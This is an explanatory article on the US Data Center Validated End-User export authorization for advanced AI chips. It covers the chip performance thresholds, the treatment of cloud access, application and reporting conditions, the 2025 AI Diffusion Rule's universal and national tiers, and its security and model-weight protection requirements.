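# Data Center Validated End-User authorizations and the conditions they pass to tenants

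## What is a Data Center Validated End-User, and why was the status created?

A Data Center Validated End-User, or Data Center VEU, is a data center outside the United States that the US Commerce Department has approved in advance to receive advanced AI chips. Suppliers can ship to an approved site without applying for a license each time. In return, the operator, which holds the chips and runs the site, accepts conditions on security, reporting and who may use the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, created the status with a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that took effect on October 2, 2024.

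Many users of such a data center are tenants. These companies, including startups, own no chips and rent computing capacity over the internet to run their own work on the operator's machines. A tenant is not a party to the authorization, but the operator's conditions can determine whether it gets access and what it has to disclose. This indirect way of regulating tenants stems from how BIS interpreted the word "export" for nearly eighteen years.

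### Exports, licenses and approved recipients

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover commodities, software and technology, including many products with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The term also covers releasing certain technology to a foreign person inside the country. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as a server going from Ireland to Kenya. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user within a single foreign country, such as one firm in Riyadh selling a server to another.

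According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items*, a US-made product stays subject to the EAR no matter how many times it is resold. The EAR can also cover foreign-made goods if their makers used certain US technology or software, which is how the rules apply to chips from foreign factories.

Many items subject to the EAR do not need a license. The exporter determines whether one is required based on the item's classification, its destination, who will receive it, and what they will use it for. If a license is required, the exporter applies to BIS for one. A license exception is a standing permission that anyone can use without applying, as long as their shipment meets the published terms.

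Validated end-user status differs from both because it attaches to a named recipient. BIS and other agencies examine the company, then publish its name, its approved sites and the eligible items in a list within the EAR. An exporter may then ship those items to those sites once it has the recipient's written certification about end use and compliance. *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), a BIS press release, called the new status a license exception, but a company cannot claim it by meeting published terms unless it is also named on the list.

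Under the Federal Register rule of October 2024, the authorization covers nearly everything a data center needs that would otherwise require a license to the destination country, not just the chips. It excludes certain military items (the "600 series") and anything that BIS controls for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. The operator may use the equipment only at its own facility. It cannot reexport a chip without specific permission, or move one within the country except to another of its own approved locations. Approval in one country does not extend to another, and the government can revise, suspend or revoke it. An applicant that does not get the status is legally no worse off, since it can still receive chips under ordinary licenses.

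### How the rules identify a chip and a buyer

Controlled items have an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI processors fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Some servers and other products have a different ECCN, for instance because they contain encryption. If such a product also reaches the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090, it is classified in a ".z" paragraph of its own ECCN, such as 5A002.z, so that the chip controls also apply to it.

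Performance, for this purpose, means total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on). The EAR formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations. Take a chip that can do 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers: its TPP is 2 × 500 × 8, or 8,000. If it runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, the TPP is again 8,000. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the score just by trading precision for speed, and where a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score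 counts.

The most tightly controlled class of processor is 3A090.a. In the version of the control list that BIS published in the Federal Register (2025), a chip belongs to this class if it has either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimeters, so a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 6.0 and meets the second test. Without that test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

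For scale, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of applications to export certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 to China, which BIS described as the Nvidia H200, its equivalents, and less advanced chips. Some rules apply to whole installations instead of single chips, and these use aggregate TPP. The license-application instructions on the regulatory site CustomsMobile define aggregate TPP as the sum of every chip's TPP, so a thousand chips at 8,000 each have an aggregate TPP of 8 million.

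The other half of the test concerns the buyer. The EAR sort countries into groups, and the most important for AI chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), D:5 includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules usually name it separately.

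BIS added a headquarters test because a Chinese company could easily get around a rule based only on the delivery address by setting up a subsidiary in a third country and buying there. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the test to November 17, 2023. An exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips to any entity that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the entity itself is located. A data center company in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai therefore counted as a Chinese buyer, even though Singapore itself was not then under the destination controls.

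### Why renting a chip was not an export

The headquarters test still applied only to whoever acquired the chips. It did not address cases where a Singaporean company with no Chinese owner buys them lawfully and rents them to a customer in Shanghai.

BIS had taken a position on renting computing capacity long before AI chips were an issue. In October 2008 a company wrote to ask whether the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, in which customers run programs over the internet on someone else's computers. BIS (2009) answered with an advisory opinion, an official letter that applies the regulations to the facts an inquirer describes. BIS concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.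 The provider was also not the exporter of any results a foreign customer took away, because the customer was the one who benefited from sending them.

The letter had limits. A provider that sends software or manuals subject to the EAR to a customer is exporting them, whether or not the EAR covers the service itself. A US person also needs a license for any service, including cloud computing, that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by saying it was not certain. Treasury Department sanctions may also require a separate license for some customers.

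Another limit bears directly on the later data center program. At the time, exporters shipped some computers under a license exception called APP, whose terms barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or over a network. BIS held that those terms still applied after a cloud provider received the computers, even if it used them only for a service outside the EAR. But BIS made an allowance for providers whose systems spread each job over a changing pool of machines, which made it impossible to tell which customer was using which computer.

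So BIS could already restrict remote users in 2009 if it wrote the restriction into the permission for the hardware. Data Center VEU applies the same principle by letting the operator obtain chips on condition that it controls who uses them. The allowance for changing pools looks less persuasive for AI work, where a large tenant may reserve a fixed block of servers for weeks, though BIS had no reason to consider that case at the time.

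BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. The inquirer described an online store whose customers used applications on a remote server without downloading them. BIS found that this involved no export of software, and so gave no basis for requiring a license, even when a foreign government was using restricted encryption software on a server in the United States. The letter does not deal specifically with renting chips, so the 2009 opinion is the main source on that point.

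Lawyers nonetheless came to treat the two letters as BIS's settled view. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the hardware would have required a license. A firm in Shanghai that could not import a processor could rent time on the same model in Malaysia. Unless one of the exceptions above applied, neither the firm nor the data center operator needed a license for the rental, although the controls still applied to the chip and to the company holding it.

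This was always less secure than a statute. BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts might bring different obligations, and it could always write a new regulation, as it eventually did. The legality of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access is now in some dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule's assertions about it "significant but contestable."

### The older program, the chip controls and BIS's reasons

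Before 2024, BIS already approved recipients in advance through a validated end-user program for named facilities in China and India. The list in the Federal Register rule shows approvals going back to October 2007, when BIS approved the Chinese operations of the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials. Holders in China may use what they receive only for civil purposes, while holders in India may also use it for military purposes. BIS renamed this older program General VEU to distinguish it from Data Center VEU. The two programs have similar frameworks, but China, one of the two countries eligible for General VEU, is ineligible for Data Center VEU, along with the rest of D:5.

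The chip controls created the need for a data center version. In October 2022, BIS restricted advanced processors, computers containing them, and transactions for supercomputers. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule in October 2023, extending the controls on advanced chips to more countries, in Country Groups D:1 and D:4 as well as D:5. D:1 lists countries of national-security concern and D:4 lists countries of missile-technology concern. Together they include states with close commercial ties to the United States, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Supplying advanced chips to a data center there now required a US license, even if its owner was local and its customers were hospitals and banks.

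BIS gave two sorts of reasons for the new status, the first of them practical. When it announced the program, BIS said that operators would meet strict requirements at the outset, and exporters could then ship to them under a general authorization instead of many individual licenses. BIS did not say in the rule how long those licenses had been taking or what the delays cost. It expected only ten applications, which suggests the status was meant for a small number of large operators.

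The other reasons concerned security and influence. In the Federal Register rule, BIS said AI is useful for medicine, education and work on climate change, but can also help adversaries with surveillance, electronic warfare and military planning. It warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. BIS still left room for chip exports to countries under the controls, because some data centers there could be "highly trusted environments" if the operator met security standards and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State had all taken part in vetting it. BIS also wanted the host government to give assurances about safe use, so each application partly involved diplomacy.

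The arrangement also appealed to BIS because of the 2009 opinion. An ordinary cloud company did not have to ask its customers' nationality, let alone report on them. A Data Center VEU has to tell BIS twice a year who its customers are and how they use its computing power, and BIS can require it to deny certain customers access as a condition of approval. A tenant that the EAR did not reach directly could still be reported to the US government because its data center operator had agreed to these terms.

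### Timeline

- October 2, 2024: BIS's rule creating Data Center VEU takes effect.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It divides Data Center VEU into a Universal type (UVEU) and a National type (NVEU), which get their own codes for export filings in the bulletin *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements.
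- May 31, 2026: BIS confirms that it still enforces the headquarters test of November 2023, including in countries that faced no chip controls before the AI Diffusion Rule.
- November 19, 2026: the remote-access rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), takes effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, requires a license for advanced chips because of who will use them remotely, when a data center is to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in D:5 countries or Macau.

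## What must an operator show and promise to be approved?

In October 2024, BIS adapted for data centers the procedure it had used since 2007 for companies in China and India, adding a longer questionnaire, more frequent reports and tighter limits on moving equipment. The main terms are in BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, and the rest are in three supplements to part 748 of the EAR. Supplement 7 is the public list of approved companies, supplement 8 sets the contents of an application, and supplement 9 governs how the agencies decide.

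This route may no longer be open. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed all of these provisions in July 2026. But *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter article, reports that the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed the Data Center VEU framework from § 748.15.

### Applicants, countries and equipment

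The operator could apply for itself, or a company that wanted to ship to it could apply on its behalf. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the US government could also nominate a candidate, which could decline. The applicant sent BIS a request for an advisory opinion instead of a license application, the same kind of request that led to the 2009 letter on cloud computing.

The data center had to be in a country where exporting advanced chips required a license, but not in a D:5 country. A site in Singapore, for instance, was ineligible because the destination controls did not yet cover Singapore.

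BIS limited eligibility by the data center's location. It put no headquarters test for applicants in § 748.15, so the text did not exclude a Chinese-owned company with a data center in the Gulf. Such a company would still have had to disclose its owners and persuade every agency on the review committee.

Approval could cover a wide range of equipment that the data center needed, but the applicant had to list each item by ECCN, down to the subparagraph, with its performance specifications and intended use. It also had to explain why the data center needed the controlled items. The operator could not use any of them for the activities in part 744 of the EAR, which include work on weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

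### What the application contained

The questionnaire in the Federal Register rule had a part for all validated end-users and a part for data centers only. In the first part, the applicant described its business, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and gave the physical address of every location where it would use the items. It also described any business or corporate ties to government or military organizations. This question covered any government, so the applicant needed to include even a hosting contract with the local health ministry.

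The data center part repeated the first part's question about government and military ties. In January 2025, BIS limited the repeated question to organizations of Macau and D:5 countries, as a later text of its *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* shows. BIS left the broader question in the first part unchanged, so the amendment probably saved applicants little work.

An applicant also had to disclose dealings with anyone on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign parties that face special license requirements, or its Military End-User List, which names companies that BIS associates with foreign militaries. In the preamble, the explanation printed ahead of a rule's legal text, BIS also asked applicants to disclose dealings with parties under Treasury Department sanctions or State Department nonproliferation sanctions. Supplement 8 itself does not include those sanctions lists, but the omission mattered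 little in practice because BIS reserved the right to request further information from any applicant.

Most of the data center part concerned security. For each location, the applicant described its physical protection and its "logical" protection, meaning the technical controls on who can log in and what they can reach. BIS gave round-the-clock monitoring and monitoring by a third party as examples. The applicant then described how it controlled its own employees' access, and explained its network architecture and service providers. It also had to submit an overview of its information security plan, covering:

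- cybersecurity
- logging and monitoring
- the amount of computing power that each type of use required
- personnel security
- the detection, investigation and reporting of incidents
- for cloud providers, the standard configuration of the service and the way tenants' identities and access rights were managed

Along with all this went a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstances prevented it.

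The October 2024 rule listed what applicants should describe but did not set a minimum level of security. Its preamble referred to compliance with relevant standards from NIST, the US standards agency, but did not specify which ones. BIS published detailed criteria only in January 2025, in *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Until then, the reviewing agencies had wide discretion over how much security was sufficient.

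The 2024 rule required applicants to have a risk management plan that would keep all Chinese-origin equipment out of the data center and all Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. Read literally, that covers power supplies and cables as well as routers. The preamble described the aim more loosely, as excluding "prohibited" technology and vendors. In January 2025, BIS instead required a plan to limit specified types of Chinese equipment, which suggests it had come to see the original requirement as impractical or broader than necessary.

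Finally, the applicant had to describe its recordkeeping system, compliance program and export control training. Someone with authority to bind the applicant then signed a statement on its letterhead. In the statement, the applicant agreed to follow the limits on use and the recordkeeping rules, and to let US officials inspect the site. It also acknowledged that diverting the items contrary to the EAR was prohibited.

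Under § 748.15, BIS treated everything in the request as a continuing statement of fact. The applicant had to report any material change promptly, both while the application was pending and after approval. For example, an operator that sold a stake to a new investor a year after approval had to update the ownership information it had given BIS.

### The host government's assurances

An operator could not complete the process alone. In the Federal Register rule, BIS listed the host government's assurances about safe use among the factors it would evaluate, but it also wrote that an interested company's national government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments." In practice, this made the assurances closer to a requirement than a factor.

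BIS did not publish a model assurance or specify who should sign it, whether one assurance could cover every data center in a country, or what would happen if a government violated it. The rule referred to the "host country" in one sentence and to the company's "national government" in the next, and these differ when, for example, a French company runs a data center in Abu Dhabi. The purpose of the assurance suggests that it should come from the host government, which has police and courts where the chips are.

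Section 748.15 directs the agencies to consider the host country's export controls and its support for the multilateral regimes, the groups of states that coordinate controls on sensitive goods. It does not mention the assurance between governments, though BIS noted that such assurances could also cover these subjects. An operator could improve its locks and logging, but it had little influence over its country's customs law. The arrangement probably favored state-backed operators, which can reach a minister more easily than a small private company.

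### How the agencies decided

The End-User Review Committee decided whether to approve a candidate. The Department of Commerce chaired the committee, which also included the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, other agencies. Under supplement 9, BIS required a unanimous vote to approve a candidate or add items to an existing approval, but only a majority vote to remove an approval or items from one.

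The same committee decides who goes on the Entity List, where the voting rule is reversed. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a company to the list, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. In both cases, the committee needs fewer votes to restrict a company than to ease restrictions on it.

The committee had 30 calendar days to decide on an application. The count began only after all the agencies had received the complete application, and it stopped whenever the committee was waiting for more information. Supplement 9 set no deadline for establishing that an application was complete, and it did not make clear whether waiting for a host government's assurance would also stop the count. An operator that scheduled its chip deliveries around a 30-day decision would therefore have taken a considerable risk.

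An agency that disagreed with the outcome could take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, under the same procedures and time limits that apply to license disputes. One department's objection was therefore not always final. Supplement 9 gave the applicant no equivalent right to appeal.

BIS wrote these procedures in 2007, when the candidates were mostly manufacturers, and did not change them for data centers. It therefore set the published time limit before the committee had to consider tenants, network design and foreign assurances.

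### The approval letter and the public list

When the committee approved a request, BIS sent a letter that named the permitted items and set out any conditions. According to the Federal Register rule, BIS would tailor the conditions to the national security and foreign policy risks of each case. The rule's examples included security measures, inspections by US officials, bans on access by certain people and companies, and limits on the computing power available to entities or countries of concern. Because these were only examples, two data centers in the same city could hold the same status under different conditions.

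BIS does not publish these letters in full. Supplement 7, the public list, has columns for the type of authorization, the country, the company, the eligible items, the approved addresses and the relevant Federal Register notices, but none for conditions.

The entries can still be specific. In the older General VEU program, Boeing's composites plant in Tianjin could receive certain machine tools only if their accuracy was no better than 13 microns. The entry for Applied Materials used asterisks to mark which items each of its Chinese sites could receive. An outsider could learn what a company was allowed to receive, and where, but not which users it had agreed to bar from its machines. A startup comparing two approved data centers would have had to ask the operators, who might have treated the letters as confidential.

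### From the first shipment to the half-yearly report

Even after approval, an exporter needed a certification from the operator before its first shipment, with the same commitments as the statement in the application. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *new data center validated end user authorization* (2024), the shipment also had to match the operator's entry on the public list, including the items, name and address. A server for an unlisted building, even one nearby, would still have needed a license.

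The exporter also had to notify the operator in writing of what it was shipping under the authorization, with the ECCN of each item. The two companies agreed in advance when these notices would arrive, and one notice could cover several shipments. BIS had introduced the requirement for the older program in its *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012). Without a notice, a data center operator might not know which conditions applied to which equipment, since items received under the authorization may stand next to items that arrived under a license or needed none.

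The operator reported to BIS twice a year, with one report due on July 15 for January through June and another due on January 15 for July through December of the previous year. Each report included the current inventory of eligible items, when they had arrived and who had received them, and information about customers and how they used the machines. Companies that shipped items to the data center from a third country also reported twice a year, giving the quantity, value and classification of what they had sent. Under the General VEU program, such companies reported only once a year, and recipients did not have to file a comparable report.

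This schedule left long gaps between reports. If chips arrived on July 1 and disappeared in August, the operator's next routine report was not due until mid-January. The operator also had to report material changes promptly, so it should have disclosed the loss sooner, but only an honest operator that had noticed the loss would have done so.

On-site reviews were the main independent check. BIS provided for periodic reviews of exporters' and operators' records, and could ask to examine them on site. The operator had agreed in its application to let US officials visit to verify its compliance with the conditions. The rule did not set a frequency or a minimum number for those visits, so the value of this check depended on how many inspectors BIS could send.

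### Moving chips and losing the status

An operator could transfer equipment within a country only to its own approved sites, a stricter rule than the one for General VEU holders. For example, an operator with approved sites in Abu Dhabi and Dubai could transfer servers between them, but it could not sell old ones to a neighboring company or lend them to an affiliate that did not share its authorization. Sending servers to Riyadh would have been a reexport, which needed specific permission from BIS even if the operator also had an approved site there. The same wording would also have required permission to send a faulty server to a repair shop in a third country.

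BIS allowed data center operators to use their items only at their "own facility," whereas general VEU holders could also use theirs at any facility over which they demonstrated "effective control." Many cloud companies install servers in buildings that belong to someone else, an arrangement known as colocation. The text is unclear about whether such a space counts as the operator's own, so a company in this position would have needed to raise the question before applying.

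The authorization's item-specific conditions stopped applying if the United States no longer required a license for the item at that location, or if the item became eligible for a license exception. In the second case, any restrictions attached to the exception applied instead. The operator remained responsible for earlier violations, and BIS could still review records of past shipments.

BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the authorization, in whole or in part, with few stated limits. Section 748.15 set no notice period and listed no grounds that BIS had to prove. When BIS revoked several General VEU authorizations in China, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gave the holders about four months, but § 748.15 did not guarantee a data center the same. A revocation would have stopped new shipments under the authorization, but the section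 did not explain what an operator should do with chips it had already installed. Whether the operator could keep running those machines, and on what terms, would have depended on the revocation notice and the approval letter, which created serious uncertainty for anyone with a long lease on them.

### Compared with applying for single licenses

Operators had reason to accept these requirements because approval made exports faster and more predictable. Exporters no longer had to wait for each license or wonder whether BIS would grant it, as BIS's *Validated End-User Program*, a page about the older program, pointed out. That is a large advantage for an operator that expects to buy chips in many batches over several years, since one late license can leave a finished data center without servers.

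The reduced "licensing burdens" that Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported were those of US exporters, while the operator had to provide the security plans and customer list and keep reporting for as long as it held the status. A company that wanted only one batch of chips would probably have done better to apply for a license.

An operator that chose licenses instead of Data Center VEU might still have had to screen its customers, because BIS can attach similar demands to a license. BIS's policy on certain chip exports to China, in the Federal Register (2026), requires the recipient to use rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. A license ties such terms to particular exports, while Data Center VEU made them part of a continuing relationship between the operator and the US government.

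BIS's estimate of the burden is little help in comparing the two routes. In the Federal Register rule, BIS counted the new requests under an existing paperwork category that averages 29.4 minutes per submission, so the ten applications it expected would take less than five hours in total. That may be a fair estimate of the time needed to submit the forms, but it cannot include writing a cybersecurity plan or negotiating with a foreign ministry.

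BIS also did not ask companies for better figures before the rule took effect. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comment in advance, and BIS issued this one as a final rule. Because of that exemption, BIS did not have to analyze the rule's effects on small businesses, and it did not do so.

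## What did the January 2025 rule change, and is any of it still law?

The October 2024 program did not specify how much security operators needed, and it required a separate approval for each country. BIS changed both in the AI Diffusion Rule (90 FR 4544; BIS 2025), which took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. It is unsettled whether Data Center VEU, which BIS created in an earlier rule, survived the rescission in some form.

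### Universal and National Validated End-Users

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups. As Gayed describes them, a small number of close allies had unrestricted access to chips, China and other embargoed countries stayed shut out, and more than 120 other countries faced national limits on computing power. BIS listed the allies in supplement 5 to part 740 of the EAR. Many of the new Data Center VEU terms depended on whether a company or site was in one of those allied countries.

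A company headquartered in a listed country could apply to become a Universal Validated End-User (UVEU). BIS described UVEU status as a single authorization to build data centers around the world, except in arms-embargoed countries. For an American cloud company with sites in a dozen countries, this was much better than applying country by country. Under the guidelines in supplement 10, a UVEU still had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. BIS could then require a license or set conditions for entering the country.

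Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes National Validated End-User (NVEU) status as a status for companies headquartered in the middle group of countries. BIS described it more broadly, as covering companies headquartered anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Companies from allied countries were therefore included, but they would usually have had more to gain from UVEU status.

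An NVEU also needed an arrangement between its own government and the United States. In October 2024, BIS had left it unclear whether assurances should come from the data center's host country or the company's home country. Supplement 10 pointed to the home country for NVEUs. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the NVEU's status. BIS could also stop a UVEU from operating in that country, so an American operator could lose the use of its authorization there over a diplomatic dispute it had no part in.

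BIS may have made the split because it was more willing to trust companies from closely allied countries with a worldwide authorization. That is likelier than the explanation in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, which attributes the split to the way the industry divides its work. Different companies may own the building, guard it, own the computers, control the logins and use the computing power. This is a real difficulty, and the October 2024 rule had dealt poorly with operators that install servers in someone else's building, but sorting companies by headquarters does little to distinguish those roles.

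### Limits on where the chips could go

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarized the UVEU limit as 7% of a company's global AI computing capacity. In supplement 10, BIS in fact set three limits:

- A UVEU could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the listed countries.
- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside the list.
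- If it was headquartered in the United States, it could place no more than 50% outside the United States, even in allied countries.

The total was the combined TPP of all 3A090.a chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Chips the company rented from another company therefore did not count toward its total.

For a sense of scale, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. Suppose an American cloud company owns 100,000 such chips. Its total is 1.58 billion TPP, which gives these limits:

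| Location | Share | TPP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Outside the listed countries, combined | 25% | 395 million | 25,000 |
| In any one country outside the list | 7% | 110.6 million | 7,000 |

The company would need sites in at least four countries to use its full 25%, since three countries at 7% each come to only 21%. For instance, it could put 7,000 chips each in the United Arab Emirates, India and Brazil, and 4,000 in Malaysia. It could place another 25,000 in allied countries, and the remaining 50,000 would have to stay in the United States.

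Now suppose it wants 1,000 more chips in the Emirates. The company must own at least 114,286 chips in total for 8,000 to be no more than 7%, so it would have to buy about 13,300 chips for other places to add 1,000 there. A startup renting in Abu Dhabi could find that its operator was unable to expand there because it owned too few chips elsewhere.

BIS counted TPP, so more powerful chips counted for more. If the company replaced 10,000 of its US chips with models twice as powerful, its total would rise by 10%, and it could keep 7,700 of the older chips in each country outside the list. Retiring US chips would lower the total and could push a foreign site over 7% even if nothing there had changed. BIS worded the limits as bans on transferring or installing chips, so it is unclear whether exceeding 7% this way would have been a violation. BIS set measurement dates, February 1 and August 1,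 only for the 50% limit.

### Limits for NVEUs and for small orders

These percentages did not apply to NVEUs. BIS set country allocations in fixed amounts of TPP for much of the world outside the allied group, under § 742.6(b)(10) of the EAR, and created an online dashboard for them. Supplement 10 does not give how much an NVEU could receive, but it refers to "relevant caps" in its rules on disposing of old chips and lists the denial of chip allocations among the penalties for breaking the terms.

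The country allocations also affected ordinary licenses. According to BIS's *Part 748*, an exporter shipping to several countries had to file a separate application for each country with an allocation and calculate the TPP going there. The exporter also had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would generally approve no more chips than the order covered, so it was hard for a company to reserve part of a country's allocation for sales it only hoped to make.

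The White House said orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips would need no license and would not count against the national limits, and that most orders were this small. Kelley Drye gives the legal limit as 26.9 million TPP per calendar year for each final recipient. A startup buying a few hundred chips for its own use would therefore have had little reason to seek validated status. The limits would have affected it mainly through the large operators it might rent from.

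### The security of the building and its computers

In supplement 10, BIS set a minimum, which the October 2024 rule had lacked. The minimum applied to both UVEUs and NVEUs, but an applicant without a record of meeting security standards could qualify with a "credible plan" to meet them.

The main requirement was that every data center meet security standards consistent with FedRAMP High. The US government uses FedRAMP to approve cloud services for federal agencies, and High is the program's strictest level. Its controls come from NIST 800-53, a catalog of security measures. BIS added nine more from the catalog, including round-the-clock guards and tests of whether an intruder could get into the building.

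An outside assessor had to attest to the operator's compliance every year, and the operator had to make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. The annual attestation was a clear improvement on the October 2024 rule, under which the main independent check was an inspection at BIS's discretion. But the operator would presumably choose and pay the assessor, which is a common weakness in auditing.

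The building had to meet parts of a Defense Department construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. BIS banned windows in the core server areas. The operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. It also needed hardware and software to detect tampering with the chips.

BIS also required procedures to "prevent seizure of chips," but did not specify by whom. Guards and alarms would help against thieves, but a data center company can do little when a host government's officials arrive with a court order and the police. An agreement between the US and the host government would probably protect the chips from government seizure better than the company's own procedures could.

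Before the chips arrived, the operator had to agree on a shipment plan with its supplier, covering approved carriers, a documented chain of custody and an inspection on delivery. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. BIS put that deadline in a paragraph about transit, so it is unclear whether it also covered chips that disappeared from a server rack months later. For those chips, the operator still had a general duty to tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a requirement, but that duty had no fixed deadline.

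On February 1 and August 1 each year, the operator had to account for the chips at each facility, for itself and all its parents and subsidiaries. The account included chips lost, damaged, relocated or resold. The half-yearly reports in § 748.15 have different dates, so an operator would apparently have had to file both.

The paragraph also contains what looks like a drafting error. Read literally, it required a facility-by-facility count of installed chips only in countries on the allied list, which left out the countries where the 7% limit applied and where BIS was most concerned about diversion. The operator did have to report its total computing power in those countries.

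### The protection of model weights

BIS was also concerned about what an operator might store on the chips. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of certain advanced models for the first time, under a new classification, ECCN 4E091. The control covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

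An operator holding such weights had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organization used. It also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights, decide how fast each one needed to send out data, and enforce that limit. If a thief could extract the weights through an interface within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API, which accepts a limited set of requests, such as a question for the model to answer.

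The six-month test is hard to pass. An interface sending out 63 kilobytes per second could leak one terabyte of model weights in six months (about 15.8 million seconds). An ordinary home internet connection is many times faster. Almost any general-purpose connection to the storage devices would therefore have failed the test, as BIS probably intended.

BIS also limited where an operator could keep these weights. Outside the listed countries, they could go only to facilities that a company from a listed country owned or operated, and only if the facility met the main security and staffing requirements by January 15, 2026. A Saudi NVEU running its own data center in Riyadh could not have stored the weights of a leading closed American model there, however good its security, but could have if it had hired an American company to operate the site.

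None of this applied to weights that a developer deliberately published. BIS also restricted what customers could train and what they could use the chips for. These restrictions mostly affect tenants.

### Owners, staff and suppliers

Supplement 10 effectively closed the program to Chinese-owned operators, which § 748.15 had not excluded. BIS required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to be free of foreign ownership, control or influence related to Macau or a D:5 country. It borrowed the test from the rules for defense contractors that handle classified information and added factors such as the operator's finances and any record of unauthorized technology transfers.

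The operator also had to report any shares that companies headquartered in those places held in it, and any money it owed them. BIS exempted investments under 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only if the operator's shares traded mainly on an exchange in a listed country, so privately held operators had no exemption. For any operator worth more than $100 million, $1 million was the lower figure, so one worth $10 billion would have had to report a Chinese stake of 0.01%.

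BIS also required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to follow the restrictions that the United States places on Americans investing in certain sensitive technologies in China. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund that owned a data center company might therefore have had to give up investments in Chinese AI that were legal in its own country. For some state-backed operators, this could have been a greater obstacle than the security standards.

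BIS required the operator to check US sanctions lists and a person's employment history before letting them enter the data center unescorted. The operator was supposed to exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service based in Macau or a D:5 country, or for a company on the Entity List. Anyone who had worked for another company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country needed additional vetting. The screening provision did not mention nationality, so it excluded a French engineer who had once worked for a listed Chinese firm but did not automatically exclude a Chinese engineer who had spent a whole career at European companies. The operator also needed a program to detect threats from its own employees.

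BIS also narrowed the October 2024 ban on all Chinese-origin equipment. Under supplement 10, the operator had to show only that it no longer depended on:

- advanced AI chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country
- equipment and services that the US telecommunications regulator lists as security risks

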